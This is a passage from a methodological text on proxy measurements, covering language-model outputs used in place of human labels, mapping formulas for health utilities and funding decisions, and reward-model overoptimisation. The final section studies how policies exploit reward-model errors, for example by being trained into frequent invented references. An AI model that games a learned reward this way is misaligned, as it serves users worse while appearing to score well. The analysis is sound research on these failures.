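TV₀ and TV₁ are the total variation distances between the two datasets in the untreated and treated groups. The distance is 0 if both datasets have the same mix of cases and 1 if they have no kind of case in common. Between the early and late Upworthy tests, the distances were 0.828 and 0.821. With *B* = 1, this gives a bound of about 3.30, which is useless because an effect on a click-through rate can't be larger than 1. The actual discrepancy was at most 0.00013, about 25,000 times smaller than the bound. Persson and colleagues explain that the bound is so large because it allows for the most erratic function possible and counts every difference between the periods, including changes that affect both groups equally. The bound also holds only if the relation between the model's answers and clicks stays the same, so it can't be used to detect a failure of comparability.

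### Using a language model's output as it is

Many researchers skip calibration and put a language model's answers directly into their analysis. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out what this requires. They distinguish measuring how well a model predicts something from using its output in place of a measurement.

One condition is "no training leakage", meaning the model must not have an advantage on the test cases from having seen them in training. Suppose a reward model saw 30 of 100 test pairs during training and gets all of those right, along with 60% of the other 70. Its measured accuracy is 72%, but it will be right only 60% of the time on new pairs.

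Ludwig and colleagues tested for leakage by asking GPT-4o to complete descriptions of US Congressional bills from the first half. It reproduced 344 of 10,000 descriptions word for word, and still reproduced 330 when told to ignore anything after the date of the bill. They also report that GPT-4o correctly predicted from the description whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence of leakage than it seems, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time. The exact completions are much harder to explain without leakage. Persson and colleagues ran a similar check on 300 Upworthy headlines, giving GPT-4o-mini the first four words of each, and found little sign that it had memorised them.

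The safest way to avoid leakage is to use a model whose weights were published before the test cases existed. Test cases can also come from confidential documents that never appeared online, or be drawn at random from a known collection. The model may have seen some of the cases drawn at random, but it will have seen about the same share of the whole collection, so the measured accuracy is right for that collection, though not for cases outside it.

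The condition for replacing a measurement is much stricter. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model's output can stand in for human measurements in every analysis and every population only if it reproduces them exactly. Even a model whose errors are always small can fail, because those errors may differ between the groups being compared. The proxy described earlier, for example, was slightly too high for patients on the drug and slightly too low for those on placebo.

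This requirement is compatible with the result of Persson and colleagues, who need far less than exact agreement. Ludwig and colleagues require it because they ask when a researcher can use raw output for any question without knowing anything about its errors. Persson and colleagues ask about only one average effect, convert the output first, and assume surrogacy and comparability. A researcher who relies on their theorem replaces a requirement on the model with assumptions about the intervention and the people, and has to defend those assumptions in each case.

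To find out how much errors matter in practice, Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine different prompts. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's share price over the following days. The estimates varied widely in size, and some had opposite signs. Without human labels, a researcher can't tell which combination of model and prompt to trust, and may be tempted to choose the one with the most interesting result.

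Ludwig and colleagues apply the same reasoning to simulated survey respondents, and Hullman and colleagues draw on it to criticise a common practice called "validate-then-simulate". In this practice, researchers show that a language model behaves like people in one setting, such as a game that tests trust, and then use it to study trust in general. Estimating the effect of an intervention in the second setting requires the model's errors to be unrelated to the intervention, and agreement in the first setting doesn't establish that they are.

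Ludwig and colleagues recommend collecting human answers for a small random sample of the new cases and using them to correct the predictions for the rest. They also consider alternatives for researchers who don't want to do this. One is to treat agreement between different prompts as a sign of the truth, assuming that their errors are independent. But prompts to the same model share its blind spots, and different models share much of their training data. A researcher who doubts that a true answer exists could instead define the concept as a particular model's output. The estimate is then correct by definition, but it describes the model and may change with a new version.

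## How prediction error changes estimates and funding decisions

When health economists use mapped utilities to estimate how many QALYs a drug adds, how much prediction errors distort the estimate depends mostly on whether they cancel out between the two treatments being compared. The errors stay the same because patients don't change their answers on the symptom form to suit the formula, whereas a policy in training changes its answers to raise its score, which makes a reward model's errors grow.

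### Why predictions bunch around the average

People with the same symptoms report different utilities, but a formula gives them all the same prediction. Predictions therefore vary less than real answers. For linear regression, Fayers and Hays (2014), in *Should Linking Replace Regression When Mapping from Profile-Based Measures to Preference-Based Measures?*, give the rule

variance of predictions = r² × variance of real answers.

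Here *r* is the correlation between the symptom score and utility, and r² is the share of the variance in utility that symptoms explain. In one cited review, the median share across 33 comparisons was 49%. At that level, the standard deviation of the predicted utilities is 70% of that of the actual utilities.

The earlier example with a single question about pain shows the effect. The predictions, 0.81 for half the patients and 0.61 for the other half, have a standard deviation of 0.10. The patients' reported utilities have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the pain score explains only 16% of the variance.

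| Group | Patients | Average reported utility | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "no pain" | 35 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Answered "some pain" | 115 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Answered "severe pain" | 50 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Pain score of 4 | 100 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Pain score of 12 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

At each pain score, the formula's average prediction is exactly right. An economic model has only the pain scores to work with, so it calculates the correct gain of 0.20 for a drug that moves patients from a score of 12 to a score of 4. If an analyst groups patients by their answers instead, the formula looks badly biased, because it seems to overestimate utility by 0.35 for people in severe pain and to underestimate it by 0.22 for people without pain.

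This kind of bunching is harmless, because an economic model only needs the average utility at each symptom level to be right. Errors in those averages are harmful, and a plot of average predicted and reported utility at each symptom level reveals them. Wailoo and colleagues stress in their guide for NICE that the plot must not group patients by EQ-5D utility instead.

A formula that uses several measures needs a plot for each. The guide compares two models fitted to the same data. One model's predictions are too low for low values of one clinical measure and too high for high values, while the other model's predictions follow the data closely. On a second measure, both models miss the averages at the high end, which the first plot does not show.

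Bunching is harmless only if comparability holds. If a trial admitted only people who call their pain severe, the formula would predict an average utility of at least 0.61, when their real utility is 0.30.

### Three knee formulas in Sweden

Kiadaliri and Englund (2016), in *Assessing the external validity of algorithms to estimate EQ-5D-3L from the WOMAC*, tested three published formulas on 1,068 people in Malmö who had frequent knee pain or knee osteoarthritis and who gave complete answers. The first two formulas were linear regressions. Barton and colleagues had fitted the first to data from 348 British people with knee pain, and the second came from 258 patients in Singapore. The third was the mixture model from the Spanish registry of people about to have a knee or hip replaced.

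The table shows the average error of each formula. A plus sign means that the predictions were too high.

| Group | People | British | Singapore | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported utility below 0.5 | 100 | +0.308 | +0.551 | +0.256 |
| Reported utility of 0.9 to 1 | 130 | −0.215 | −0.183 | −0.096 |
| WOMAC total 0–10 (mildest) | 195 | −0.081 | −0.053 | +0.048 |
| WOMAC total 10–30 | 326 | −0.021 | +0.013 | +0.004 |
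| WOMAC total 30–50 | 336 | −0.085 | +0.034 | −0.119 |
| WOMAC total 50–100 (worst) | 211 | −0.143 | +0.135 | −0.218 |

Kiadaliri and Englund conclude that all three formulas overestimate utility in severe health states, which could make treatments look less beneficial than they are. But they base this conclusion on grouping people by reported utility, and even a perfect formula would show the same pattern in those groups. Among people with the worst WOMAC scores, only the Singapore formula overestimated utility. The British and Spanish formulas underestimated it, so they would exaggerate the benefit of relieving severe knee problems.

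The Spanish formula probably failed because the Spanish and Swedish patients were not comparable. The Spanish patients had an average utility of 0.29, compared with 0.718 for the Swedes, and their WOMAC scores were about twice as high. Swedes with bad knees evidently reported better general health than Spanish surgical patients with similar WOMAC scores. Part of the Singapore formula's error arose because it predicts Japanese utilities, which cover a narrower range than the British utilities the researchers compared them with.

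Despite this, the Singapore formula had the lowest mean absolute error, 0.108, against 0.148 for the British formula and 0.161 for the Spanish one. The Singapore formula's predictions all fell between 0.57 and 0.84. Since 71.5% of the Swedes had utilities between 0.65 and 0.80, a formula that always predicts values near that range has a low mean error, even if its predictions barely change with health.

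### Patients in poor health

Versteegh, Rowen and colleagues (2010), in *Mapping onto Eq-5 D for patients in poor health*, studied the lower end of the scale in two groups of patients with blood cancers and one with arthritis. They too found that predictions were too high when reported utilities were below about 0.5, which by itself could be harmless. They then selected patients who averaged below 45 out of 100 on a cancer questionnaire's scales of daily functioning. About 86% of them reported an extreme problem on the EQ-5D, which triggers the British value set's extra deduction.

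The table shows average utilities for patients with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma who were below the cut-off. The published formula came from 199 people with oesophageal cancer. Versteegh and colleagues fitted the separate formula only to patients in poor health with multiple myeloma, another blood cancer.

| Questionnaire | Patients | Reported | Published formula | Separate formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
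| First | 25 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Second | 17 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Third | 16 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 13 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

These errors are harmful because the averages are still wrong when patients are grouped by symptoms. Across all the lymphoma patients, the published formula looked very accurate, giving an average of 0.61 on the first questionnaire when the reported average was 0.60.

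The separate formula was more accurate but still 0.11 too high on the fourth questionnaire. The samples were also small. One of the 25 patients on the first questionnaire apparently filled in the EQ-5D incorrectly and got a utility of 1, which raised the reported average from 0.15 to 0.18. Only 18 arthritis patients were in poor enough health, too few to fit a separate formula.

*Mapping to Estimate Health-State Utility from Non–Preference-Based Outcome Measures* (Wailoo, Hernandez Alava and colleagues, 2017) warns that such biases make effective treatments look less cost-effective than they are. This is true of a drug that gets patients out of poor health. If it moves them from a true utility of 0.10 to one of 0.70 for a year, it adds 0.60 QALYs, but a formula that predicts 0.32 for the worse state and 0.70 for the better one gives only 0.38. A drug that keeps patients alive for an extra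 year in the worse state looks more cost-effective than it is, because it adds 0.10 QALYs and the formula gives 0.32.

### Stretching the predictions

Fayers and Hays propose to replace regression with linear equating, a method from educational testing. Suppose half of a year group takes one exam and half takes another. A fair conversion puts a student in the top 5% on the first exam in the top 5% on the second. Regression wouldn't do this, because it predicts a less extreme score for a student at either end. Linear equating gives each person a score as many standard deviations from the mean on the new scale as on the old one:

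equated utility = mean utility + (SD of utility / SD of symptom score) × (symptom score − mean symptom score).

If high scores mean bad health, the analyst first reverses the symptom scale. The regression formula is the same as the equating formula, except that it multiplies the second term by the correlation, *r*. Equating therefore removes the bunching, but its mean squared error is always larger than that of the regression line, which is the best straight line. When *r* is 0.7, equating's typical error is about 8% larger.

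Fayers and Hays accept this drawback because they want equivalent scores on two scales rather than the most accurate prediction. Among other conditions, they require that both questionnaires measure the same thing, that the conversion works equally well in different groups, and that the correlation is at least 0.70. By their count, as many as half of published mapping studies fail the last condition.

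Equating scores is the wrong way to estimate QALYs, though, because an economic model depends on how much utility changes when symptoms change, not on whether the spread of scores matches. If regression gives the right average utility at each symptom level, equating exaggerates the differences between levels. With a correlation of 0.7, it multiplies every difference that regression predicts by 1/0.7, so a true gain of 0.10 becomes 0.14.

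In *Does linear equating improve prediction in mapping?*, Lamu (2020) tried a version of the method on data from 943 people with heart disease in six countries. They had completed both the EQ-5D-5L and MacNew, a 27-question form about living with heart disease. Lamu first compared five kinds of regression, then rescaled each set of predictions to match the mean and standard deviation of the reported utilities. The table shows the results for the best regression with the value set for England.

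| | Reported | Before equating | After equating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.206 | 0.154 | 0.204 |
| 1st percentile | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 5th percentile | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Median | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 95th percentile | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Equating removed the underestimates at the top and most of the overestimates at the bottom, and Lamu concludes that it may give more accurate utilities. But the table compares two distributions, so the people in the lowest 5% of predictions may not be the same people as those in the lowest 5% of reported utilities.

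Lamu's figures suggest that the original predictions had about the right scale. The predictions correlated at 0.77 with reported utilities, so the best-fitting slope was 0.77 × 0.206 / 0.154 = 1.03. People whose predictions differed by 0.10 therefore reported utilities that differed by 0.103 on average. Equating stretches a predicted difference of 0.10 to about 0.13, which would exaggerate a treatment's benefit by roughly 30%. All these figures come from the sample that Lamu used to fit the formula, so neither version has been validated on other patients.

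Hays, Revicki and colleagues used linear equating to predict scores on another preference-based measure, the HUI-3, from a general health survey. The predicted scores were close to the observed ones overall, but the differences tended to be larger for older people. This is a warning sign because, according to Fayers and Hays, a conversion should work equally well in different groups.

### From a utility error to a funding decision

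Suppose a treatment costs £6,000 more than the current one and adds 0.20 QALYs. Its ICER is £30,000 per QALY, in the middle of the £25,000 to £35,000 range that NICE uses to judge whether a treatment is good value. If mapping predicts a gain of only 0.15 QALYs, the ICER is £40,000, above the range. To bring it back to £30,000, the company would have to reduce the extra cost to £4,500.

A very small error can cause this. If the 0.20 QALYs come from a utility gain of 0.05 that lasts four years, predicting a gain of 0.0375 produces the ICER of £40,000. The difference of 0.0125 is about a tenth of the average error for an individual patient in the studies of knee formulas. Underestimating the QALY gain changes the ICER more than overestimating it by the same amount. A predicted gain of 0.15 QALYs raises the ICER by £10,000, while a predicted gain of 0.25 lowers it by £6,000.

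The Swedish results show how far formulas can disagree. Suppose a treatment moves people from the worst WOMAC group to the group scoring 10 to 30, which raises their utility by 0.30 for a year at an extra cost of £9,000. If the formulas make the same average errors as in Malmö, they give these results:

| Source of utilities | Utility gain | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' own EQ-5D answers | 0.30 | £30,000 |
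| British formula | 0.42 | £21,300 |
| Singapore formula | 0.18 | £50,600 |
| Spanish formula | 0.52 | £17,200 |

This is only an illustration, since the Swedish study surveyed people once and couldn't measure whether anyone improved. Still, the treatment would look like a bargain under two of the formulas and far too expensive under the third. Kiadaliri and Englund point out that a company could pick whichever formula favours its product.

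### Uncertainty that goes missing

Predictions that bunch together also give narrow confidence intervals. According to Fayers and Hays, with a correlation of 0.7, an interval calculated from predictions is only 70% as wide as one from patients' own answers. In an example from Versteegh and colleagues, in which lymphoma patients live for five years, the average was between 2.64 and 3.31 QALYs using the reported utilities and between 2.80 and 3.32 using the published formula.

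Some of this narrowing would be legitimate if the formula were known exactly, because averaging predictions removes random differences between patients with the same symptoms, and those differences carry no information about the average. But analysts have to estimate the formula from a limited sample, and they ignore the resulting uncertainty when they treat its predictions as if patients had reported them.

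Take the line fitted earlier, with its slope of −0.025 and its predicted gain of 0.10 for a drug that lowers pain by four points. In a trial with 200 patients per group and a standard deviation of 4 points in their pain scores, the standard error of this gain is 0.01, and the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.12. Suppose the slope itself has a standard error of 0.005. Over four points, that adds an uncertainty of 0.02, and the combined standard error is

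√(0.01² + 0.02²) = 0.022.

The interval now runs from about 0.06 to 0.14. A trial ten times as large would narrow the first interval to between 0.094 and 0.106 but barely change this one, because more trial patients provide no information about the slope.

Simulation can include both sources of uncertainty:

1. Draw a plausible set of coefficients for the formula, using their standard errors and the covariances between them.
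2. Draw a plausible result for the trial, such as a pain reduction of 3.7 points.
3. Calculate the utilities, the QALYs and the ICER from these draws.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the spread of the results.

In economic models that follow individual patients instead of group averages, the analyst also adds a random error to each patient's prediction. Leaving it out misrepresents the trial, according to the task force report. If some simulated utilities exceed 1, Wailoo and colleagues want analysts to report how often this happened and what they did about it.

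Multiple imputation applies the same idea to a trial's dataset. The analyst makes, say, 20 copies of the dataset and fills in the missing utilities in each one with a new draw of the coefficients and new random errors. The analyst then estimates the treatment's effect in every copy, averages the estimates, and calculates the variance of that average as

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B.

*W* is the average squared standard error within a copy, *B* is the variance of the estimates between copies, and *m* is the number of copies. If the standard error within each copy is 0.020 and the 20 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.015, the combined standard error is 0.025. When the formula comes from patients outside the trial, this rule can make the interval somewhat too wide.

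Neither method accounts for the risk that the formula doesn't suit the new patients. The Spanish registry supplied 7,072 observations, so sampling error can hardly explain why the formula was off by 0.218 for Swedish patients with the worst knees. Repeating the analysis with a different formula gives a better idea of this risk than drawing new coefficients for the same formula.

### Thirty-nine decisions with a different value set

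Even with a perfect formula, someone must choose which preferences to predict. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* converted every 3L utility in the economic models for 39 NICE decisions to a predicted 5L utility and changed nothing else. Its median results appeared earlier, and the table shows its average results.

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in ICER |
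|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other treatments that extend life | 11 | Mixed (up in 7) | Mixed (down in 7) |
| Treatments that improve only quality of life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

The results differ because the new values are higher and closer together. The old value set deducts an extra 0.269 for extreme problems in 211 of its 243 states. Suppose the value of a poor health state rises from 0.40 in the old set to 0.60 in the new one, and the value of a good state rises from 0.80 to 0.85. A drug that moves someone from the poor state to the good one for a year used to add 0.40 QALYs and now adds 0.25, so its ICER rises by 60%. A drug that gives someone an extra year in the good state used to add 0.80 QALYs and now adds 0.85, so its ICER falls by about 6%.

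The 61.4% measures sensitivity to the choice of preference signal. It isn't the typical size of a mapping error, because the old and new utilities are different targets. The conversion from 3L to 5L, fitted to about 50,000 people's answers, may have added some error, but the study can't show how much because the patients in the original trials didn't also answer the 5L form.

Because the researchers also picked decisions to get enough of each type of treatment, the averages may not hold for all of NICE's work. NICE cautions that 11 ICERs are too few to generalise to every treatment that improves quality of life. It doesn't expect a significant negative effect on access to such treatments, partly because most of those in the sample added very few QALYs, so a small price cut can lower their ICERs substantially.

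The price cut needed depends on what the drug replaces. Undoing a 61.4% rise requires reducing the *extra* cost by 38%. If a £10,000 drug replaces one that costs £9,000, a price cut of 3.8% is enough. If it replaces nothing and has no other effect on costs, the company has to cut the price by 38%.

### A cancer trial where the formula hardly mattered

*Evaluation of the performance of algorithms mapping EORTC QLQ-C30 onto the EQ-5D* (Franken, de Hond and colleagues, 2020) used data from a Dutch trial in advanced colorectal cancer. After initial chemotherapy, patients received either further treatment with two drugs or observation only. Patients completed both the EQ-5D and a cancer questionnaire, so the researchers could compare the ICER based on reported utilities with those from three mapping formulas.

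| Source of utilities | Observation | Further treatment | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' own EQ-5D answers | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.179 | €168,048 |
| Formula from two blood cancers | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.191 | €157,908 |
| Formula from myeloma and breast cancer | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.178 | €169,812 |
| New formula from this trial | 0.836 | 0.837 | 0.174 | €173,141 |

The mapped ICERs ranged from 6% below to 3% above the ICER from reported utilities. All four are so high that a health service willing to pay, say, €100,000 per QALY would reject the treatment whichever formula it used.

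The formulas were not especially accurate. The one from two blood cancers overestimated utility by 0.047 in the observation group and by 0.036 in the treatment group, which erased the small advantage that treated patients reported. These errors had little effect because utility was nearly the same in both groups, so most of the QALY gain came from differences in how long patients spent in each stage. The researchers also used the formulas only for the first stage. After the cancer progressed, all four calculations used the same utilities from the literature.

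When a treatment mainly adds time, an error in utility changes the QALY gain roughly in proportion. If patients gain 0.2 years at a utility of 0.83, a formula that predicts 0.87 overstates the gain by about 5%. When a treatment only improves quality of life, the gain depends on a small difference between two utilities. If the treatment raises utility from 0.80 to 0.85 and the formula predicts 0.80 and 0.89, the same 0.04 error overstates the gain by 80%. Franken and colleagues warn that the choice of formula might matter more in a model with larger differences in utility.

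## How prediction error grows when a system is optimised against it

When a developer optimises a policy against a reward model, part of the rise in score comes from better answers, and part from answers that the reward model overrates. The size of each part depends on how hard the developer optimises and what kinds of errors the reward model makes.

### Choosing the answer with the highest score

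The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-*n* sampling, which needs no training. The policy generates *n* answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose each answer has a true value *V*, and the reward model's score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an error independent of *V*. *V* and *X* are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

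This reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 75%, which would be a good result on many of the benchmarks described earlier. The 75% can be derived by plotting the difference between two answers' true values against the difference between their errors. Every direction from the origin of this plot is equally likely. The model ranks the pair wrongly only if the difference in errors is larger in size and has the opposite sign, which is the case in a quarter of the directions.

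Now let the developer pick the best of 100 answers by score. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's average score is 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's:

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u / 2.

The winner is therefore worth about 1.77.

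| Answers to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The errors average 0 across all answers but 1.77 among answers that scored highest out of 100. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate. For example, a health service that funds the five drugs with the highest predicted benefit out of 100 should expect less benefit than predicted, even if the mapping equation that produced the predictions has no overall bias.

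Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average before choosing. In the example, that means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change which answer scores highest. Shrinking changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others.

The curse alone doesn't make optimisation harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the formula above in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that, under the formula's assumptions, the true value always rises with the score.

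### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1, while true values stay as they were. The error distribution is then heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above *x* falls more slowly than exponentially as *x* grows.

Among 10 answers, the largest error is typically around 3, so an excellent answer can still win. Among 10,000, the largest error is typically around 100 and the next largest around 70, while nearly all true values lie between −4 and 4. The answer with the largest error therefore wins almost regardless of its quality, and the winner's true value averages about 0.03. As *n* grows, the winner's score keeps rising, but its true value rises at first and then falls towards 0.

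Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this more generally. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of answers that score above a threshold approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, as in the normal example, the average true value of those answers grows without limit, provided that true values have no upper limit.

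Developers usually base the penalty for moving too far from the starting policy on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. Picking the best of *n* answers gives a KL divergence of about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 3.6 for the best of 100.

Kwa and colleagues show that a penalty on KL divergence can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose one answer in a million has an error above 1,000, and those errors average 2,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it uses answers with errors above 100,000 instead, it can get the same gain by giving them once in 10,000 answers, and the divergence drops to about 0.001. The penalty is then very small, and the answers need not be any better.

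This doesn't seem possible with the two public reward models that the researchers tested. They used one of them to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string was only about 1.9 points above average and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.

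Even when errors have light tails, optimisation can still select middling answers if the errors depend on the kind of answer. Suppose only middling answers, with true values between −1 and 1, have errors, which are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With enough answers to choose from, the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, even though much better answers are available.

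### Answers that the linking data never covered

Best-of-*n* sampling chooses among answers the starting policy already writes. Training makes high-scoring answers more common in the next batch, including kinds that hardly ever occurred in the linking data.

Suppose one in 1,000 answers from the starting policy contains an invented reference. People who noticed it would rate the answer 1 point below the others, but the reward model scores it 3 points above them. All other answers have a true value and a score of 0. According to the formula behind DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

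| | Starting policy | Trained, β = 0.5 | Trained, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an invented reference | 0.1% | 29% | 96% |
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.86 | 2.87 |
| Average true value | −0.001 | −0.29 | −0.96 |

The reward model is the same in every column. Testing it on the starting policy's answers would barely have revealed the problem, because at most 0.2% of random pairs of those answers include an invented reference.

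Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy's regret, its shortfall in true value compared with the best policy. For a given distribution of linking data, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic distributions for which a reward model meets that level and still leads to a policy with high regret, and this can still happen with a KL penalty.

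The example shows both parts of the result. The reward model's average error on the starting policy's answers is 4 × 0.001 = 0.004, so a developer who required an average error below 0.001 would have rejected the reward model. But if only one answer in 10,000 contained an invented reference, the average error would be 0.0004 and the reward model would pass. With β = 0.3, such answers would still make up 69% of the trained policy's output.

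More data from the starting policy may not help either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that when a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, unlimited data makes it as accurate as possible only on the kinds of answers it was fitted to. For example, suppose people prefer longer answers only up to 300 words, and the starting policy never writes more than 250. A model whose reward rises linearly with length will fit a million comparisons of those answers well, but it will be wrong once the policy's answers reach 400 words.

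### The overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the score but lowers true quality. Tracking it with human raters is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

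With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-*n* sampling;
- R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how fast quality rises at the start, and β reflects how strongly errors then reduce it. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty. With best-of-*n* sampling, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed it with a run up to 60,000.

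Larger reward models and more comparisons raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimizer's curse with normally distributed errors can't make quality fall, so the researchers attribute most of the decline to unfamiliar answers.

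Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's comparisons used in place of the gold score.

The 2022 experiments didn't yield a clear rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

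√min(ln M, K).

The proof treats the quality of answers as draws from a normal distribution, like the example at the start of this section. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, so even perfect use of the data can only identify the best of those. The best of 2*M* normal draws is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. *K* is limited because moving to the best of *n* answers requires a KL divergence of nearly ln *n*.

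Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model's best achievable gold score closely followed the predicted √ln *M* curve, although ln *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest model. Both curves flatten quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln *M* by only 40%.

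According to this rule, a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can let the KL divergence grow by about 2.3. But the researchers used the gold model to find where quality peaked, and a developer who has only the reward model can't do this.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

If errors on new answers matter, accuracy on old ones may be a poor guide to choosing a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this on short stories.

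They started with pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. On 21,000 of these pairs, they trained a 32-billion-parameter judge, which agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. This judge served as the reference for the rest of the study. It relabelled about 21,800 other pairs, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller judges of two kinds:

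- *Answer-only* judges learned from labelled examples to state which story was better.
- *Thinking* judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and reinforcement learning rewarded them when the verdict matched the label.

Thinking judges agreed with the reference more often than non-thinking judges at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%.

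Each judge then trained a policy, which wrote two new stories per prompt. The judge compared the stories in both orders, and DPO updated the policy. Every ten steps, the reference judge rated the policy's stories on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows how much higher the peak rating was for the policy trained by the answer-only judge.

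| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) |

Non-thinking judges were less accurate than thinking judges, but they trained the better policy in seven of eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. Policies trained by thinking judges also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for policies trained by non-thinking judges. In one run, the judge's rating of the policy it was training rose by about 160 points between steps 320 and 460, while the reference's rating of that policy fell by about 300.

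Judge accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy quality within a single training run. A thinking judge saved after 250 training steps (79.2% accuracy) trained a better policy than the same judge saved after 300 steps (82.3%).

"Better" here means better according to the learned 32-billion-parameter reference judge, as no person compared the policies' stories. The reference is an answer-only judge from the same model family, Qwen3, so it may share more preferences with the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used another, much larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is compatible with no difference. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side's peak opened with the same line, which readers of more than one story would probably dislike.

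The study also can't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge learned by different methods. The table's intervals reflect only which comparisons happened to enter the ratings, not how much the ratings might differ after a second training run. That difference could be large, since one policy's rating rose by 128 points in ten steps in a separate comparison.

The experiment shows that ranking judges by their accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can give a different order from ranking them by the policies they train. Two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they err on different pairs. Judge size was a more dependable advantage. With answer-only judges and a 4-billion-parameter policy, moving from a 4- to a 14-billion-parameter judge raised the peak from 1,488 to 1,719.

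### Twelve thousand human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, an older experiment, did use people. In September 2024, researchers trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. The original Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer each reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, a lower-scoring one became the rejected answer, and researchers used DPO to train the copies on these pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and three unaltered Llama models.

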